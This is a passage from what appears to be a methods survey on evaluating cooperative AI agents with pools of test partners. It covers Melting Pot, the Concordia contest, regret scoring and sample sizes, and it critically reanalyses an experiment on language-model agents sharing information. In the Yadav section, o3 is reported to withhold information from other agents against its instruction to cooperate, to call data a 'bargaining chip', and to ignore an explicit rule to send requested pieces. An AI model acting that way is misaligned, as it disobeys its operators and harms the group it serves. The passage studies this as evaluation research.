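The simplest pool consists of partners that follow hand-written rules. *PopGen* (2026) describes four for Overcooked, a game in which two players make and serve soup. The first partner only fetches onions and loads the pot, and the second only fetches a dish and delivers the soup. The third loads the onions and starts the pot but never serves, and the fourth waits at the pot until the soup is ready and then serves it. Each partner leaves a different part of the job to the tested agent. If the agent does well with the partner that loads and badly with the partner that delivers, it probably has trouble loading.

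Rules for a conversation are harder to write, because the tested model can reply with anything. Wu and colleagues used branching scripts of fixed lines. Other language models gave each of the tested model's messages a label from a short list, such as "complies", "challenges" or "hedges", and the label determined the scripted teammate's next line. The two main labelling models agreed on 81% of messages, and a third decided the rest. Although the teammate's lines are fixed, a mislabelled message can send two similar runs down different branches.

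Writing partners by hand also requires knowing which partners are realistic, and *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) points out that this knowledge is often unavailable. It takes less work to use agents that already exist, such as those from other training runs or copies saved early in training. But agents from one training method tend to behave alike, and they may resemble the partners the tested agent trained with, which makes the test easier than it looks. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested the same agents with both kinds of partner and found that, on familiar layouts, they did moderately better with unfamiliar trained teammates than with hand-written ones. *ConventionPlay* (2026) avoids this resemblance to training partners by building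 some of its test partners independently of every training population.

Another option is to prompt a language model to act out a personality. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) did this with GPT-5-mini, using agreeable, extraverted and neurotic personalities. Such partners are easy to make, but the evaluator doesn't know what rule they follow, and the tested agent may not need to play differently with each one.

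### Partners that call for different replies

A pool can look varied and still test only one thing. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players score by moving to the same landmark. Suppose the pool contains several teammates that all walk to landmark A by different routes. An agent that always goes to A does perfectly with all of them but fails with any teammate that goes to B. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the highest expected score with it. All the teammates that walk to A have the same best response, so Rahman and colleagues call the differences between them superficial.

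Their method, BRDiv, generates teammates without this redundancy. It trains several teammates at once, each together with its own best response, and then pairs every teammate with every best response. The training favours high scores in matched pairs and low scores in mismatched ones. Two teammates that differ only in their route can't meet this condition, because a response that suits one also suits the other. (Training can also meet it in an unwanted way, by producing partners that sabotage anyone unfamiliar.)

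Rahman and colleagues generate teammates for training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, apply a similar idea to evaluation, mostly in Overcooked. They list events that can happen in the game, then create many candidate partners by adding a bonus or penalty for some of these events to the ordinary reward. They also train a best response to each candidate. They keep the ordinary reward so that no candidate learns to sabotage the task.

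The method then chooses a subset of partners. Let θᵢ be a list of how often each event happens when the i-th best response plays with its partner. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ, and the method looks for the subset of partners that gives the matrix K the largest determinant. For two lists scaled to length 1, the determinant is 1 − (θ₁ · θ₂)². It equals 1 if the two best responses have no events in common, 0.36 if their similarity is 0.8, and 0 if they are identical. Adding a partner whose best response duplicates one already in the subset makes the determinant 0, so the method leaves that partner out. Finally, Wang, Zhang and colleagues add earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

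This requires training two agents for every candidate, which is practical in a simulated kitchen but much less so in an office task for language models. Someone also has to write the list of events, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list may not capture the partners an agent will really meet.

Choosing partners for the diversity of their best responses can also exclude partners that an evaluator needs to measure a disposition. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, always defecting is the best response both to a partner that always cooperates and to one that always defects, so a pool chosen this way would keep only one of them. But the evaluator needs both partners to distinguish an agent that returns cooperation from one that cooperates or defects with everybody. Diversity of best responses works well for testing whether an agent can coordinate with strangers, but to learn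 how the agent treats them, the evaluator should choose partners that agents with different dispositions would respond to differently.

### The Melting Pot protocol

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, turned the idea of a pool into a full test procedure for agents that learn from rewards. They separate the *substrate*, which is the map, the objects and the rules, from the *background population*, the agents that the organisers supply as partners. A substrate together with a background population makes a scenario. The first version had over 80 scenarios. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded it to over 250 scenarios on more than 50 substrates, and allowed players in the same game to have different roles. A test has four steps:

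1. The organisers prepare the background agents and keep them out of all training.
2. The developer trains agents on the substrate, with no limit on time or method.
3. The organisers seat the trained agents, now called the focal population, with background agents they have never met. Nobody retrains them.
4. The organisers average the returns of the focal players and leave out those of the background players.

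If m of the players are focal and Rᵢ is the total reward of player i, the score is (1/m) Σ E[Rᵢ], summed over the focal players only. The expected value E averages over chance in the game and over which agents fill the seats. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the total reward of all players would not work as a score throughout the suite, because it is always zero in a purely competitive game.

A scenario is in *resident* mode if focal players outnumber background players, and in *visitor* mode if the reverse is true. In *universalization* mode, copies of one focal policy control every player, which tests what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

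The same agents can rank differently under the three modes. Suppose each of eight players plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the other seven. The payoffs are those used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), and the background players always cooperate. The last two columns give the focal players' average points per round.

| Mode | Seats | Focal players always cooperate | Focal players always defect |
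|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 1 focal, 7 background | 3 | 5 |
| Resident | 7 focal, 1 background | 3 | 1.57 |
| Universalization | 8 focal | 3 | 1 |

Only visitor mode with a single focal player isolates one agent. A visitor scenario can also have three focal players out of eight, and those three can affect one another. In resident mode, replacing the tested agent changes seven of the eight players at once, so each copy also faces different partners. Universalization mode is self-play, so it has all the difficulties described earlier.

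An agent's isolated return also doesn't measure how cooperative it is. In the visitor row, the defector scores higher than the cooperator but lowers the average of the seven background players from 3 to 2.57. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording the background players' returns as a secondary measure, to check whether the tested agents do harm that their own scores leave out. For claims about an agent's disposition, this secondary measure is often more useful than the main one.

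Melting Pot also draws its focal players from all the agents a training method produced, so a score describes the method unless the developer submits a single policy. In one of the first results, agents that learned to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents that learned to maximise their own reward. Perhaps agents that train in a helpful group come to rely on help that strangers don't give.

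### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the Melting Pot design to language-model agents. Concordia is a program for running simulations in text. Agents read a description of their situation and write what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens next.

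The contest used five substrates. Merchants haggled over the price of fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, and the elders of two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, contestants on a reality show played small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The background players followed patterns familiar from human groups, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or conditional cooperation. The organisers used both visitor and resident modes, so the overall score doesn't strictly isolate a single agent.

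The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent had to run on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as the memory and the sequence of prompts, so the contest compared ways of using one model. During development, teams could test their agents in public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, including some with uncooperative background players.

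The organisers scored each agent by its individual return, which a language model assigned. They had designed the scenarios so that an agent generally had to cooperate skilfully to do well for itself. Because raw scores from different scenarios aren't comparable, they ranked the agents with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns head-to-head wins and losses into a single number. The top five submissions and the organisers' baseline agent then played one another in a final round.

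The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams reported much higher scores in development than in the evaluation, which suggests they had tuned their agents to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce usable output. It was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are probably a poor guide to how well current agents would do.

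The effect of changing the partners is of more lasting interest. The table gives each finalist's Elo rating and rank in the unseen scenarios and in the final round.

| Agent | Unseen scenarios (26 agents) | Final round (6 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
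| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The leader came last in the final round, and the fourth-placed agent won. Some of this may be noise, because only 26 points separated the top five in the unseen scenarios, and Smith and colleagues warn that Elo is unstable when agents are close. Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth instead of last, but they gave the same winner. The former leader's design may also explain its result, since it picked a personality to counter the players it faced, which may work better against fixed patterns than against other contestants' agents.

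### How the mix decides the ranking

This can happen even without noise. For example, Model X scores 90 with cooperative partners and 20 with exploitative ones, while Model Y scores 70 and 50. If a share c of the pool is cooperative and the rest is exploitative, X averages 20 + 70c and Y averages 50 + 20c.

| Share of cooperative partners | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76 | 66 |
| 60% | 62 | 62 |
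| 40% | 48 | 58 |

Neither model's behaviour changes from row to row, so the mix of partners determines which model wins. An average score therefore applies only to a pool with a stated composition. If the evaluator knows roughly which partners the agent will meet in use, the pool should match them. Otherwise it is safer to publish the score for each type of partner, so that readers can apply their own weights.

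When Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared five training methods in Overcooked, the ranking depended on the choice of partners. In one kitchen layout, HSP came first and COLE fourth with human partners, but the two swapped places with partners trained by self-play. The rank correlation between the human and self-play orders was only 0.10, while partners selected for diverse best responses gave exactly the same order as humans. In a second layout, the correlation with the human order was 0.70 for self-play partners and 0.90 for the diverse ones. Five methods in two layouts are not much evidence for any one way of building a pool, but they show that testing with a convenient pool can put the wrong method first.

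*NestRL* (2026) found a similar effect with a language-model agent using GPT-6.1 in a cooking task. The agent succeeded every time with partners that didn't adapt. It also did well with adaptive partners that could prepare any recipe, because it could pick one and let the partner follow. When partners differed in which recipes they could prepare, its success rate rose from 16% to only 46% over repeated episodes with the same partner. The choice of test partners determined whether the language-model agent or agents trained by reinforcement learning did better.

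The mix of partners also affects which model ranks first in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, which gives equal weight to eight kinds of difficulty with a teammate. At default settings, Gemini 4 Argon averages 76.6 and GPT-6 Astra 76.5. Argon scores 30 and Astra 16 in the category where a teammate presses hard for its own split of some resources and threatens to walk away. Without that category, Astra would lead by 85.1 to 83.3. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but nothing suggests that agents meet all eight difficulties equally often.

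### Regret and worst-case scores

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights for the partners by using either of two kinds of score. A worst-case score is the agent's lowest score with any partner in the pool. *Regret* is the best score any agent could achieve with a given partner minus the tested agent's score with that partner, and the evaluator reports the largest regret over the pool.

Suppose the best achievable score is 95 with the cooperative partner, 55 with the exploitative one, and 10 with a newly added obstructive one.

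| Partner | Best achievable | X's score | Y's score | X's regret | Y's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 95 | 90 | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Exploitative | 55 | 20 | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| Obstructive | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With the first two partners, Y does better on both measures. Its worst score is 50 against X's 20, and its largest regret is 25 against X's 35. When the obstructive partner is added, X has the better worst-case score, 10 to 5, even though agents have almost nothing to gain or lose with that partner. The largest regrets stay the same. The worst-case score therefore still depends on which partners are in the pool, and a single hopeless partner can determine it. Such partners usually have little effect on the largest regret, but to calculate regret the evaluator has to know the best achievable score with each partner.

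*Average* regret wouldn't help. The average best achievable score is the same for every agent tested with the pool, so subtracting each agent's average from it leaves their order unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead divide an agent's score with each partner by the best response's score. This stops partners with high-scoring games from dominating the average, but the weights still matter. In the example without the obstructive partner, X and Y would tie when the pool is 72% cooperative instead of 60%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also average only the middle half of the results, which makes the score more stable but could drop the partners with which an agent fails.

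Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained agents separately for each of the three goals. In their simplest test, the agent played a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine hand-written partners and a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each player 4 points a round. The other payoffs were the usual 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

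| Agent trained for | Average score | Worst-case score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Best worst case | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Smallest largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |

Each agent scored best on its own measure. The agent trained for the worst case learned mostly to defect, because its worst partner always defects and no agent can earn more than 1 point a round with that partner. Training concentrated so heavily on this partner that the agent never learned how to play with one that cooperates. Its regret is 9 because two copies of it earn 3 points by defecting and would earn 12 by cooperating. In this game, an evaluator who ranks agents by their worst case would put the one that mostly defects first.

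Villin and colleagues then tested the same agents with 512 random variations on the original rules. This time the agent trained for the worst case also had the highest average, 8.34, compared with 8.07 for the agent trained for the average. An agent trained to do well on average may therefore do so only with the pool it trained with.

The main drawback of regret is that the evaluator has to compute the best responses. In a cooking game, Villin and colleagues estimated each one by training an agent for 10 million steps per scenario. Agents trained to minimise regret mostly did worse than agents trained for the worst case, possibly, they suggest, because the estimated best responses were too rough. If an evaluator underestimates the best achievable score with a partner, every agent's regret with that partner looks too small. Short games with scripted partners avoid this problem because the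 evaluator can compute the exact optimum, as in the shared-risk game.

### How many partners a pool needs

Even with the right mix, an average over a few partners can be far from the average over all the partners they stand for. Suppose the evaluator draws P partners at random from a large population and runs the tested agent R times with each. A single result is then the agent's true average, plus a deviation due to the partner, plus a deviation due to chance in that run. If the standard deviation is s_p between partners and s_r between runs with the same partner, the variance of the measured mean is

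s_p²/P + s_r²/(PR).

The first term shrinks only if the evaluator adds partners, because all R runs with a partner share the same partner deviation. The second term depends only on the total number of runs. With s_p = 15 and s_r = 20, here is what 1,000 runs achieve:

| Partners | Runs with each | Variance from partners | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 45 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
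| 50 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

With five partners, the standard error would still be 6.7 points even after a million runs. If the evaluator treated the 1,000 runs as independent, the standard error would appear to be well under 1 point, and a 3-point difference between two models would look decisive.

Testing both models with the same partners cancels out difficulty that affects both models equally. The remaining error from sampling partners depends on how much the difference between the models varies from partner to partner. This variation is large for X and Y, since X leads by 20 points with cooperative partners and trails by 30 with exploitative ones. In a population that is 80% cooperative, X is better by 10 points on average. But if the evaluator draws only five partners, Y scores higher 6% of the time and the two tie 20% of the time, however many runs there are. With 50 partners, X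 fails to lead only about once in 1,000 draws.

Published pools are often small. *PopGen* uses four hand-designed partners per environment. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests each agent with five unfamiliar partners and runs five episodes per partner in each of two roles, or 50 episodes in all. With the standard deviations assumed above, the standard error would be 7.3, and 85% of the variance would come from the partners, so running more episodes with the same partners would barely reduce the error.

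The formula assumes that partners are drawn at random, which is true of hardly any pool. If the evaluator cares only about the partners in the pool, the first term disappears, but the claim then covers only those partners. Partners can also be closely related. Fifty agents from five training runs may provide little more information than five agents would, so counting training runs, or families of rules, is safer than counting individual partners.

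Worst-case scoring instead favors fewer partners with more runs each, because it depends on a single partner's result. With 50 partners and 20 runs each, the standard error of each partner's score is 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 for five partners and 200 runs each. The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be too low. If an agent did equally well with all 50 partners, its lowest measured score would be about 10 points below its true score. An evaluator who wants both measures can spread most of the runs across many partners, then retest the agent with the few lowest-scoring partners in fresh runs.

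## Automating one side of an exchange to tell refusal from inability

A low score does not show whether an agent was unwilling to help its partners or unable to, however well the evaluator chose them. The most direct attempt to separate these two explanations in language models is the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, the source of the earlier example about asking and helping. They had a program take over either the asking or the helping, and attributed the remaining failures to the model. Their conclusion is fairly convincing for OpenAI's o3, but much less so for the smaller o3-mini.

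### A task in which sharing is free

Ten agents play for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with its own set of about ten. Every agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four pieces drawn at random from the 100. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, with no limit on the number of actions. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents face no penalty for sending a piece, and they keep a copy.

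A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it and nothing for the agents that supplied the pieces, so an agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no reason to send pieces or to withhold them. But every agent is prompted to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others, and an agent following that instruction should always send.

The best policy is for an agent to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit a task as soon as all four pieces have arrived. Each task then takes two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program following this policy averaged 204 tasks, because pieces spread through the group over time and some new tasks needed fewer requests. Yadav and colleagues use 204 as the ceiling.

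They ran eight models in three conditions and compared them with a fourth in which the program did everything:

- At baseline, the model decides what to request, what to send and when to submit.
- With automatic requests, the program asks the listed holders for every missing piece in every round. The model still decides what to send and when to submit. Any shortfall is supposed to come from withholding, delaying or falsifying information.
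- With automatic fulfilment, the program truthfully answers every request. The model still decides what to request and when to submit, so any shortfall is supposed to show a lack of competence.
- With both sides automated, the group reaches the ceiling.

The table gives the number of finished tasks as a percentage of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic fulfilment |
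|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Automating one side of the exchange distinguished o3 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although both did badly at baseline. o3 did well once the program answered its requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once the program made its requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly fail to cooperate, actively withholding information they could have sent.

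They also report that capability does not predict cooperation, based on a correlation of 0.16 between baseline output and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model gave the better answer. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction. Baseline output also depends on both asking and helping, so it isn't a measure of cooperation.

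### The evidence that o3 was unwilling

When the program took over its requests, o3 behaved much as before. It answered 62% of requests, compared with 60% at baseline, and finished 31 tasks instead of 34. A stable tendency to hold information back would produce this pattern.

The agents' written explanations support the same conclusion. Every reply had to include a "private thoughts" field explaining the agent's strategy for that turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for set phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first, excluding phrases such as "wait for replies" that may be innocent. The phrases they searched for appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

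These notes are weaker evidence than their name suggests. The prompt's example reply lists actions before the explanation, so a model following that format writes its explanation after choosing its actions. The search also counted every use of "leverage", including its ordinary use as a verb, and most of o3's matches came from terms like this. Still, word choice alone can't easily explain a difference between 39% and zero, and o3 also described specific bargaining plans.

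Another o3 note suggests that the model may have misunderstood the rules: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Senders keep a copy of each piece they send, but the standard prompt doesn't mention this and describes sending as a way to "transfer" information. An agent that expected to lose the piece might withhold it even while trying to maximise the group's revenue. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy would test this explanation.

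Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the baseline. In one, they hid the other agents' revenues, the public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. In another, they added the optimal policy to the prompt as three short rules. In the third, they paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared. The table shows how each change affected the number of finished tasks, next to the share of notes containing withholding or bargaining language.

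| Model | Notes with such language | Limited visibility | Explicit rules | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | +22% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | +49% | +99% | +75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | +26% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | +114% | +64% | +20% |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | +29% | +25% | +20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | +4% | +21% | +10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | +1% | +2% | +1% |
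| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | −15% | +6% | −5% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which suggests that the model could have shared more all along. But the bonus adds to the system's revenue, so it gives an obedient agent, as well as a selfish one, a new reason to share. It raised the share of requests o3 answered by 9 percentage points, but it also raised the share of ready tasks o3 submitted from 45% to 77%, although it paid nothing for submitting.

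The explicit rules included an instruction to send information to any agent that requested it. With this instruction, o3 answered 57% of requests, slightly fewer than before. It may have ignored the instruction or had trouble keeping up with its messages. Reluctance to share is probably the best single explanation for o3's low output, but it doesn't explain why o3 left its own finished tasks waiting.

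The changes do not confirm the experiment's classification of models very well. Yadav and colleagues describe the explicit rules as a remedy for models with low competence, but GPT-5-mini gained the most from them. It had reached 95% of the ceiling in the competence test and was classed as unwilling to cooperate based on the other test.

### Why refusal is a poor explanation for o3-mini

At baseline, o3-mini answered nearly every request and submitted nearly every task it could. With automatic requests, everything got worse.

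| Model and condition | Tasks finished | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, baseline | 102.8 | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| o3-mini, automatic requests | 35.0 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, baseline | 78.7 | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, automatic requests | 38.0 | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, baseline | 161.0 | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic requests | 202.2 | 95.9% | 96.2% |

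(A figure above 100% means that agents also sent information nobody had requested.)

When requests were automatic, the o3-mini group's output fell by two-thirds. The automatic requests must have changed how the agents behaved, because the group would have finished at least as many tasks if the agents had kept treating each request as they did at baseline. GPT-5-mini's output halved, even though it answered a larger share of requests than before.

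Unwillingness to help others also wouldn't explain why an agent leaves its own finished tasks unsubmitted. o3-mini used withholding or bargaining language in only 0.1% of its notes. The notes came from runs that averaged just 27 tasks, so such language isn't rare merely because successful games were selected.

Too many requests could do this to a willing agent. Each agent starts with about ten of the 100 pieces, so a four-piece task lacks 3.6 pieces on average, and the 20 open tasks together lack about 72. If agents sent one request per missing piece, each would receive about seven requests in the first round. To answer each one, an agent has to find it in its message history, check it against a list of what it has already sent, and write the correct recipient, the exact name of the piece and its numerical value in a strict format. It does all this in the same reply in which it submits its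 own tasks.

If the agent overlooks a request or gets a name wrong, the other agent's task stays open and the program requests the piece again in the next round. As copies spread, the program also sends the same request to several holders. An agent that falls slightly behind therefore gets more work from repeated requests than one that keeps up. This feedback might explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86% of the ceiling with automatic requests while o3-mini reached only 17%.

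The message counts fit this explanation. Multiplying messages per task by the number of tasks gives about 450 messages per run for o3-mini at baseline and 820 with automatic requests. If the response rate is the number of sends divided by the number of requests, these totals include about 220 sends at baseline and 350 with automatic requests. So o3-mini probably sent more information while the group finished a third as many tasks. Thirty-five finished tasks and 20 open ones can use at most 220 pieces of information, so many of the 350 sends were probably duplicates or useless. These are rough estimates from published averages, and the two conditions may differ slightly in how messages were counted.

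Over 10, 20 and 30 rounds, o3-mini finished 55%, 50% and 49% of what the perfect program finished, so a longer history did little harm by itself. In a group of 20 agents, it finished 47%. If workload is the explanation, the problem is more likely the number of requests per turn than the length of the transcript or the size of the group.

Automatic fulfilment can't distinguish refusal from inability, because it never tests whether an agent can answer requests. It shows that o3-mini can ask and submit when it has nothing else to do. Yadav and colleagues treat the high scores in this condition as proof of technical ability, so they attribute failures with automatic requests to unwillingness. But those failures could also come from an inability to send the right pieces to the right agents under load, which none of the four conditions measures separately.

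### How a little withholding stops a whole group

Small failures also have an outsized effect on the group's total because tasks never expire. If an agent can't get one of the four pieces a task needs, that task takes up one of the agent's two places until the run ends.

Suppose nine agents play perfectly and the tenth does too, except that it never sends anything. About 35% of all tasks need at least one of the ten pieces that only the tenth agent holds. The probability that a partner's new task needs none of them is

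(90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.65.

Each of the partners' 18 places therefore produces an average of only 1.8 finished tasks before a blocked task fills it. Together the partners finish about 33 tasks and the refuser finishes 20, so a single refuser among ten agents cuts the group's total from 204 to about 53, or 26% of the ceiling. The same would happen if that agent were willing to send but made a formatting error every time it tried.

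Scattered failures do much less damage, because the program repeats unanswered requests. Suppose every task needs four pieces from others, and each piece arrives in any given round with probability 0.765, o3-mini's response rate with automatic requests. The group would then finish about 137 tasks, compared with about 181 at the baseline response rate of 0.946. The drop in the response rate would thus explain a loss of about a quarter, but o3-mini's actual loss was two-thirds. The rest must come from something the averages don't show, such as replies with the wrong pieces, failures concentrated on a few holders, or late submissions.

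The response rate is also an imperfect measure of willingness. The perfect program never refuses, yet its response rate in the larger group was 85%. For o3-mini at baseline, the rate is 94.6% in one of the paper's tables and 70.5% in another, with the same number of finished tasks. The published share of ready tasks submitted is 45% for o3, which seems too low for a group that finished 34 tasks. No more than 20 tasks can remain open at the end of a run, so the group must have submitted at least 63% of the tasks that became ready. The measure may count a waiting task again in every round, in which case it reflects delay more than failure to submit.

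An evaluator could resolve much of this by checking the logs of individual requests to see which went unanswered, whether the same holder kept ignoring requests for the same piece, and whether replies contained what the other agent had asked for.

### Ten copies of the same model

All ten agents ran the same model in every condition, so changing the model also changes its partners, a weakness the experiment shares with self-play. Automating requests isolates the role of answering requests and submitting tasks, but ten copies of the model still perform that role together.

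Automating one side matters if each agent's behavior depends on what the others do. Suppose a model shares freely with any agent that has shared with it and stops after two unanswered requests. In a group of copies, a few early mistakes could end sharing altogether. The same model might share throughout if it had nine scripted partners that always answered. An evaluator who saw only the group of copies would call the model uncooperative, although its policy is to return help.

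Yadav and colleagues print an example context that shows how such reactions might develop. By round 12, the agent has recorded that one partner seems cooperative, another seems trustworthy and a third has stopped responding. Messages also contain offers to trade. The example may only be an illustration, since the agent's list of holdings omits pieces it has received. But if real agents saw the same omission, they might have requested pieces they already had.

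### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest improvement is to put one tested agent among nine scripted ones. The scripts would request what they need, answer every request truthfully and submit immediately. The evaluator would then record which requests the tested agent answers, how quickly and with what errors, instead of inferring this from the group's total. Runs would also be cheaper, because each would need 20 model replies instead of the 200 needed with ten models. The cost of five ten-model runs would therefore pay for about 50 runs with one model. Agents whose willingness to answer depends on their partners would need a separate test with scripts that sometimes withhold what they are asked for.

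An evaluator comparing two conditions should keep the number of requests the same or vary it on purpose. If each agent receives eight requests per turn, one that deliberately refuses half of them and one that is willing but can answer at most four will both answer four.

| Requests per turn | Agent that refuses half | Willing agent with a limit of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% answered | 100% answered |
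| 4 | 50% answered | 100% answered |
| 8 | 50% answered | 50% answered |
| 16 | 50% answered | 25% answered |

A test with eight requests per turn can't distinguish these agents, but a test with any smaller number in the table can. The requests should also have the same wording in each condition. Models' own requests often come with an offer or an explanation, and an agent may treat a bare automatic request differently.

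The evaluator also needs to know whether the agent can answer requests when told exactly how. The evaluator can write the response rate for n requests as w × c(n), where w is the agent's willingness and c(n) is the share it can answer correctly in one turn. Automating the requests measures this product at a high n. To estimate c(n), the evaluator can present the same number of requests and spell out what to send, to whom and with what value. If o3-mini completed only 78% of the sends with these instructions, its 76.5% response rate with automatic requests would imply a willingness of about 0.98, compared with 0.765 if it completed them all.

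The calculation assumes that willingness doesn't change with the workload or the wording of the instruction. A model that prefers to withhold may still obey a direct order, which would make it look able but unwilling. That classification is right if the question is what the model does by default. The explicit rules that Yadav and colleagues tried are not an adequate check, because they state the general policy and leave the agent to find the requests and copy out the names and values.

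Evaluators can also give the agent a single action that correctly answers every outstanding request. Using it takes almost no skill, so a willing but overloaded model should use it nearly every time. If a model knows that it keeps its copies and that the group benefits, yet repeatedly declines this action, inability is no longer a plausible explanation. This test would be especially useful for o3. Evaluators can also correct single actions in a recorded run, which shows how much each mistake worsened the outcome but not why the agent made it.

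### Removing the partner or supplying the plan

The same idea appears in a test of customer service, this time with one tested agent. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, built a telephone company's help desk where an agent guides a simulated user through repairs to a phone. The user, played by GPT-4.1, has tools of its own, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent can't operate them. The test has 114 problems and three modes:

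- In the default mode, the agent has to find the fault and guide the user through the repair.
- In the no-user mode, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls all the tools itself.
- In the oracle-plan mode, the agent gets the correct sequence of actions but still needs the user to carry out some of them.

In the default mode, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the problems and o4-mini solved 42%. Without the user, their success rates were 18 and 25 percentage points higher, respectively. Supplying the plan also helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. The models could often work out a repair but not guide someone through it, and they could also fail at the reasoning. The test separates reasoning ability from the ability to guide a user, which a single success rate combines, but it doesn't measure willingness.

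Like automatic requests, the modes have the weakness of changing several things at once. The no-user mode gives the agent the criteria for success, which it might otherwise have to learn from the user, and increases its tools from 13 to 43. Some of the 18- and 25-point differences may come from better information instead of easier communication.

The effect of one kind of help also depends on what else the agent has to read. Barres and colleagues wrote a second manual with more detailed procedures. It slightly improved results in the default and no-user modes but made them worse when the agent also had the correct plan. They suggest that the two sets of instructions confused the models. The failures therefore can't be divided into a fixed share caused by reasoning and a remainder caused by communication.

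In the default mode, success fell close to zero for repairs with more than seven actions. Working without a user raised success by 30 to 40 points on short repairs but by less than 20 on long ones, so guiding the user was not the only obstacle.

Some failures come from the simulated user. Annotators found that its mistakes prevented success in 3 of 50 telephone conversations. If such mistakes made success impossible in 6% of GPT-4.1's conversations, they would explain only about 3 of the 18 points it lost. Ordinary differences between users can matter far more. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report on a Korean language model, gives success rates on the telephone problems with two models playing the user.

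| Tested agent | GPT-4.1 plays the user | GPT-5.1 plays the user |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 65.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.5% | 24.2% |

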